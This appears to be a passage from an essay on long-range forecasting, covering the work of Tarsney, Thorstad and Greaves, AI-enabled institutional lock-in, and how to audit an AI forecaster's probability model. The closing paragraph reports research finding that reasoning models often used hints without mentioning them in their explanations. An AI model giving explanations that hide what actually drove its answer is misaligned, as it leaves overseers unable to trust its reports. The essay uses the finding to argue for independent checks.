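For example, let a be 0.1% and b be 0.05%. After 1,000 years the probability is 48% if single control exists today and 26% if it doesn't. After 10,000 years it is 33% either way. A forecaster could therefore give the right probability for the distant future without knowing anything about the first settlements, but would have to know the two rates, and the rates would have to stay constant for 10,000 years.

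### Tarsney's model

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models how the influence of our actions fades over time. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most. The challenge is that we might be so bad at predicting those effects that near-term effects should still decide what we do.

Tarsney compares spending money on a definite benefit soon with spending it to make civilisation's survival slightly more likely. The second option loses its value if a later event makes its success irrelevant. For example, a second catastrophe could destroy a civilisation that survived the first, or, if humanity died out, another intelligent species could evolve and build a civilisation anyway. In Tarsney's model, events like these happen at a constant rate r.

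In one version civilisation stays the same size, so the expected value of having survived is proportional to

∫ e^(−rt) dt = 1 / r

In the other version it spreads through space at a constant speed. The number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, which gives

∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6 / r⁴

This leaves out some details of Tarsney's model, such as the lower density of stars outside our galaxy, but it shows why r matters. Dividing r by ten makes survival ten times as valuable in the first version and 10,000 times as valuable in the second.

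Using mostly cautious values for the other quantities, Tarsney finds that the long-term option is better if r is below about 0.0135% a year, assuming expansion into space. Without expansion, r must be below about one in 100 million a year. Nobody can measure a rate that low or show that it will stay low.

Uncertainty about r favors the long-term option. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that r is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.001%. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 9%, nearly all of it from the less likely rate. Averaging the two rates first gives 0.012%, which is far too low. An auditor should therefore ask for the whole range of rates, not just the average.

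Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if we simply maximise expected value, but that the result may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Some people think it is unreasonable to base decisions on such probabilities. The model shows that a very small amount of predictability could be worth acting on if enough is at stake, but it doesn't make the distant future easier to predict.

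### Thorstad's doubts

In *The Scope of Longtermism* (2021), David Thorstad argues that for most decisions, we can't find an option whose expected long-term benefits outweigh the short-term ones, partly because few human actions are known to have lasting effects. Economists have looked for such effects, for example by asking whether regions that farmed with ploughs centuries ago still have less equal roles for men and women. Critics reply that some of their results could arise because neighbouring places resemble each other for other reasons.

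Thorstad also gives three reasons to doubt forecasts over centuries or longer. Forecasters have little record of success that far ahead, and many people who study forecasting are sceptical that such forecasts can be made. Deciding what to do also requires forecasting how good or bad an outcome will be, which is harder than forecasting whether it will happen.

Long-range forecasting lacks a track record partly because it has seldom been tested. Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year results weaken the argument that such forecasting is impossible, but they give us no reason to trust any particular forecast for 2500.

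The last of Thorstad's reasons applies only to some questions about cosmic allocation. We can ask who will control most nearby star systems without deciding whether that would be good, but someone who wants to use the answer to choose a policy also has to answer the second, harder question.

### Greaves on not having a clue

Hilary Greaves asks what we should do when we can't tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two cases. One is simple cluelessness. For example, helping someone across a road slightly changes when many people do things, which could eventually change which children are born and lead to a future tyrant or a future hero. Because we have no more reason to expect one than the other, Greaves argues that we can treat these possibilities as cancelling out.

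Complex cluelessness arises when we have real reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. For example, preventing deaths from malaria could change the size of a population, with both good and bad long-term effects. Similarly, the space treaty might keep the powers equal, or it might create an inspectorate that later takes over. These arguments don't cancel out just because we can't tell which is stronger.

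One reply is that a rational person should weigh the arguments as well as possible, choose a probability and act on it. An AI forecaster can always do that, but a reader who sees only its answer of 62% might not know that equally reasonable assumptions give 20% or 80%. Another reply is that the forecaster should report the whole range. This is more honest, but if a treaty looks good at one end and bad at the other, governments can't decide from the range alone whether to sign.

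Greaves and William MacAskill are more optimistic in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that we aren't clueless about everything, because some choices affect whether the world enters a state that tends to last. Human extinction is the clearest example, since it is hard to reverse. A division of the stars might be another, if it gives every owner the means to defend its share.

### If the future locks in

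The calculations above assume a constant r, but r could fall. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 500 years, the chance that the arrangement survives never drops below about 49%. If r stayed at 0.1%, that chance would be 0.005% after 10,000 years.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution last for millions of years or longer. Past rulers died, and their successors had different aims. AI systems could keep exact digital copies of an institution's goals, correct any copying errors and enforce the rules without aging. If one such institution became powerful enough, there might be no rival left to overthrow it.

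A lasting lock-in would make the far future easier to predict. Suppose we knew that one of five equally likely arrangements would become permanent by 2100. A forecaster would give each a 20% chance of being in place in 2500, and the same chance in the year 1,000,000. Once we saw which one had become permanent, we could be confident about both dates. The long-range question would become a question about the next few decades, for which track records and intermediate questions are more useful.

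It is hard to know whether an arrangement is permanent. If it lasted from 2100 to 2150, the chance of its being undone in any given year, r, could still be as high as 6%, because an arrangement with that rate would have a 5% chance of lasting 50 years. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years. People would therefore have to judge the lock-in by examining how it works.

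Part of that examination would be technical. Suppose an institution stores its goals in three places, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks. The chance that at least two copies are damaged is only about 0.03%, so the institution could nearly always restore the original by comparing the copies. Engineers can check that calculation and add more copies. It is much harder to check whether the people or AI systems holding the copies will always try to follow the goals.

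### What to ask of an AI forecaster

An auditor should start by asking for a model that other people can run. Suppose an AI forecaster gives an 11% chance that a single authority will control most nearby star systems in 2500, and explains it as follows:

- There is a 50% chance that people or their machines will settle enough systems in time.
- If they do, there is a 30% chance that one authority will control the expansion in 2200.
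- The yearly chance that it then loses control is 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of lasting until 2500.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.74, or 11%. The auditor can see that the model leaves out authorities that arise after 2200 and ask the forecaster to add them.

The next step is a sensitivity analysis, which varies one assumption at a time to see how much the answer changes. The ranges here are only illustrations.

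| Assumption | Range tried | Chance of single control in 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough systems settled in time | 20% to 80% | 4% to 18% |
| One authority in 2200 | 5% to 70% | 2% to 26% |
| Yearly chance of losing control | 1% to 0.01% | 0.7% to 15% |

In this example, the forecaster should work hardest on estimating the chance that one authority is in control in 2200. For a forecast about the year 12,200, the yearly chance of losing control would matter most, because raising it from 0.01% to 1% would lower the answer from about 6% to practically zero.

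The New Mexico repository shows why this is useful. The department had estimated an 8% chance that a borehole would hit pressurised brine under the repository. EPA made it use a range of 1% to 60%, which hardly changed the predicted performance. By contrast, an early analysis, *Drilling rates for oil and gas near the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, found the results "highly sensitive to the assumed drilling rates". Experts could have argued about the brine for years and learned little about whether the site was safe.

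A forecaster should also give a range for its final answer. If all three assumptions in the example take their lowest or highest values together, the chance of single control ranges from 0.05% to 54%. That range overstates our uncertainty if the extremes are unlikely to occur together. The forecaster would do better to say how likely each value is, draw many combinations at random and report the spread of the results. Assumptions that tend to go together, such as fast settlement and weak central control, should vary together in these draws.

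EPA's rules for expert judgment suggest further requirements for AI forecasts. The department must publish every expert's opinion, including those it doesn't use. An AI's developers could likewise publish every run of a forecast instead of choosing one. The department also can't use expert judgment in place of data it could reasonably collect. When EPA reviewed the first application for WIPP, it found that 149 of the model's input values lacked an adequate explanation. The department improved its records for all but one, the size of the waste particles, which EPA made it convene experts to estimate.

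An AI's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The auditor should rerun the forecasting model given in the explanation, without the AI, and check whether it gives 11%. If it does, people can judge its assumptions on their merits, wherever the AI got them.
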